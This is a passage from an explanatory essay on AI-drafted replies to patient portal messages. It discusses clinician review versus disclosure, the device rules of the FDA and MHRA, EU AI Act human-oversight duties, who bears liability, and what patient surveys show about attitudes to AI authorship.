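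### Why a nominal review may be enough

Clinics have a reason to prefer reviewing AI-drafted replies to telling patients that AI wrote them. In a Duke University study, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), patients were slightly less satisfied with a reply when they learned that AI had written it. A clinic can avoid this by having a nurse read each draft instead, and the review costs least when the nurse reads quickly.

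Suppose two clinics send the same generated explanation of a blood test. The first sends it automatically, with a notice that it was generated and a telephone number. At the second, a nurse approves 60 such messages in half an hour and, because she has approved them, they include neither the notice nor the number. The second clinic's patients may be slightly safer, because the nurse will catch some mistakes. But when she misses one, the patient has less reason to doubt the message and may not know whom to call.

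The physicians in Biro's simulation read and reviewed their drafts but missed most of the faulty ones. California would not have required a disclosure notice on any of those faulty replies, because a physician had reviewed them.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A clinician who reads a draft carefully and corrects it has made it her own, as a doctor does with a letter that a secretary typed. Patients might also start to ignore a notice that appeared on every message. But these arguments depend on careful review, and the law requires only that review took place. A medical board could decide that clicking "approve" without reading doesn't count, but it would struggle to prove that someone who opened a message never read it.

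The exemption doesn't specify when the review must happen, but the notice has to be in the message when the patient receives it. A clinic that leaves out the notice because a physician will review the message 15 minutes after it is sent is taking a legal risk.

### When the software is a medical device

If software counts as a medical device, its maker has legal duties of its own. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains where it draws the line in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but it interprets a binding statute. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

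- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory equipment or monitors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

FDA's examples include software that gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up steps to help a professional assemble discharge papers. The software is not a device if the professional can also check the basis for its suggestions. A separate part of the same statute exempts software for purely administrative work, according to the agency's slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

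A drafted portal reply is harder to classify. It often contains one instruction, such as "stop the tablet", and FDA considers a specific treatment directive to fall outside the third criterion. However, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Whether a draft qualifies for this exception could therefore depend on the message. For the man with epilepsy and a new rash, stopping and continuing the drug both carry risks, so a draft with a single confident answer would be hard to defend.

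FDA also considers urgency. It does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. The agency notes that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. One of its examples of a device is software that analyses a patient's information to detect a stroke or sepsis and alerts a professional. By the same reasoning, a filter that looks for strokes in portal messages and alerts a nurse would probably be a device.

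The fourth criterion has a weakness similar to that of California's exemption. It covers whether the software is meant to let clinicians check the basis for its recommendations, not whether busy clinicians actually do so. FDA suggests that some developers may need to test this with users, and drafts with planted errors would suit such a test.

Software that gives recommendations to patients is a medical device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some lower-risk products. Removing the clinician can therefore change a tool's legal status as well as its safety. A hospital that bought software to draft replies for nurses may not be legally allowed to let it send them automatically.

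In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published its own examples on 29 July 2026. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) covers products that turn speech into text, including those that also draw on the patient's record. The table compares MHRA's approach with FDA's. Some entries apply the agencies' general rules to uses that neither gives as an exact example.

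| What the software does | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a discharge summary for a clinician to review | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Not a device if it only presents existing information |
| Suggests diagnoses to a clinician | Often outside enforcement if the clinician can check the basis and the decision isn't urgent | Device |
| Decides on follow-up tests and orders them without a clinician | Device | Device |
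| Advises patients about treatment | Device, though FDA may not enforce the rules if the risk is low | Device if the maker intends it to guide treatment |

Under British rules, whether a program counts as a medical device depends heavily on what its maker says it is for. A program that only summarises consultations is not a device, but the same program becomes one if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer elsewhere doesn't undo such a claim.

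The MHRA's decision also makes part of NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes out of date. Version 2 of that guidance treats a product that summarises with generative AI as likely to be a medical device, and refers to a supplier registry that requires device registration. A hospital that reads only the older document could think that a regulator oversees its summarising tool when none does. The hospital must still meet the NHS clinical safety standards and make sure that staff review the text.

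### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

Article 14 requires more than that someone read a message. A nurse who sees only the first line of a draft, or who can't stop a system that keeps making the same mistake, doesn't have effective oversight in this sense. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a developer could provide every control and staff could still miss most of the dangerous drafts.

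The duty doesn't apply to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the law firm CMS, the duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the later group.

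Even then, Article 14 will cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, which may exclude many tools that draft texts for a clinician to review. The rules for devices could also change before 2028. The amended Act lets the European Commission limit particular requirements where device law already gives equal protection, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed changing how the Act lists medical device law, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*.

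Two other parts of the Act affect hospitals sooner. The amendment replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning. But it did not postpone the transparency duties of companies whose systems interact directly with people, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, points out in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Patients who chat with an automated system should therefore be told that it is automated, years before Article 14 applies.

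### Should the clinician carry the blame?

Many doctors object that these rules make them responsible for errors they have little chance of preventing. BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that the MHRA's decision "dismayed" doctors and patient advocates, partly because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess. Before that decision, SSLMCs, which advises family doctors in England, told practices that the practice or the individual would be liable for unsafe use.

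In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians argues that a summarising tool does more than administrative work because it selects what is important enough to include. If it leaves out something relevant, responsibility will fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals than if the product were a regulated device. The College's concern fits the evidence that omissions are harder to notice than wrong statements.

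The objection is strongest when the clinician has the least control. She usually didn't choose the software, can't see its instructions and doesn't decide how many drafts she must review in an hour. Kaas and colleagues' worry about a "moral crumple zone" applies here. Blaming her may also leave the cause in place, since the hospital can discipline one doctor and then give the next one the same 60 drafts to review.

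However, a patient needs someone to hold responsible. If no clinician answers for a message, the hospital may blame the supplier, and the supplier may reply that its contract required the hospital to check everything. A patient recovering from a stroke would struggle to settle that dispute. If a named clinician is responsible, the patient can question that clinician and, if necessary, report them to a professional body. Responsibility also gives the clinician a reason to read each message carefully and to refuse to sign one they haven't checked.

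This is a good argument for naming someone, but not for making the reviewing clinician solely responsible. The patient could bring her claim against the hospital, which can then recover costs from the supplier under their contract. The clinician would answer for mistakes she had the time and information to catch, and a named executive would answer for the workload and the choice of software. The patient would still know where to bring a claim, and the people able to change the system would have a reason to do so.

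Clinicians who are responsible for reviewing automated drafts must be able to refuse unsafe conditions. If a nurse reports that she can't review 60 drafts in half an hour and her manager tells her to continue, a record of that exchange should count in her favour. Otherwise, she is held responsible for a risk that the hospital controls.

### What patients want

A 2026 survey asked 1,185 patients to choose between a faster AI reply and a slower one from a clinician. TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* reports that 57.4% preferred the AI reply for logistics, such as appointments and refills, and 50.6% preferred it for general, nonmedical questions. For medical questions, such as a new symptom, 63.1% would wait for a clinician.

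The choice combines speed and authorship, so the survey can't show how many would accept an AI reply that was no faster. More than half favoured AI for logistics, but a large minority did not. The survey also counted refills as logistics, but a patient who asks for a quick renewal of naproxen hasn't necessarily agreed that nobody should read her remark about black stools.

Patients were more cautious about mental health, where 63.9% wanted to hear directly from a therapist, 50.2% were comfortable with AI messages that a therapist had reviewed, and 44.3% were comfortable chatting to AI alone. These percentages add up to more than 100 because someone may prefer a therapist and still accept AI when no therapist is available.

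According to TechTarget, nearly everyone in a set of interviews with 40 patients at an academic medical centre, published in 2026, insisted that a clinician review AI drafts before sending them. Most also wanted to know when AI had written a draft. They mostly saw portal messages as a way to get things done and thought AI could help busy clinicians reply sooner. For worrying test results, though, many expected more care and reassurance, and some wanted the clinician to write the message or speak to them in person.

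Most of these patients wanted both review and disclosure, while California's law lets a clinic provide review instead of disclosure. Forty people at one centre can't represent all patients, but their answers suggest that a clinic can follow the law and still withhold something its patients want to know. Patients who don't know how often clinicians miss errors may also expect more from a review than it delivers.

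The Duke survey is the most detailed test of the effects of disclosure. Cavalier and colleagues ran it from October to December 2023 with a panel of 2,511 volunteers, mostly current or former patients. Of these, 1,455 took part. Each participant received up to three invented exchanges, about a refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer, with replies written by either physicians or GPT-3.5. The researchers separately varied whether the message named a human author, an AI author or neither, so some labels were false.

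People preferred the AI replies, rating them 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. The AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed. Disclosing AI use had a smaller, negative effect. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when the label named AI than when it named a human, and 0.09 points lower than with no label. Even so, 78% of people who saw an AI label were satisfied, compared with 82% who saw a human one.

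People responded to messages with no label much as they did to messages labelled as written by a human. Anand Chowdhury, one of the researchers, suggests in Healio's *‘Reassuring’ findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025) that patients may assume a human wrote a message unless someone tells them otherwise. If so, leaving out a notice lets a false belief stand. He also concludes that disclosure won't alienate patients, which fits the small drop in satisfaction.

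The seriousness of the topic made no clear difference to the effect of disclosure at Duke, but it mattered a great deal in the 2026 survey. Participants in the two studies answered different questions. Those at Duke rated a finished reply that physicians had already checked for accuracy, while those in 2026 chose who should answer. Someone can like a reply about a possible cancer and still not want software to send it. Attitudes may also have changed since 2023, and the Duke respondents were older and better educated than the panel members who didn't respond.

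Satisfaction is a poor guide to safety, because a warm, detailed reply may please a patient but omit the instruction to go to hospital. In the 2024 study *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, laypeople were most satisfied with AI answers to heart questions, but clinicians rated answers about hormone disorders highest for information and empathy.

The wording of a notice matters too. In a follow-up survey, 893 of the Duke participants ranked five versions, and the most common first choice (33%) was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That could be fair if Dr. T. had substantially rewritten the draft, but it would give her too much credit if she had only approved it. On an unreviewed message in California, it would probably not meet the requirement to disclose that AI generated the text. "Software drafted this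 message and Dr. T. reviewed it" would be more accurate, provided she had reviewed it.

Cavalier and colleagues also consider letting each patient decide whether to receive such information, though they expect this to be difficult in practice. The 2026 survey proposes studying a similar choice between a quick reply and human review. Patients could reasonably make that choice for appointments, but it is riskier for symptoms, because a patient who thinks she has a cold may choose the quick reply when she needs a nurse to call her at once.
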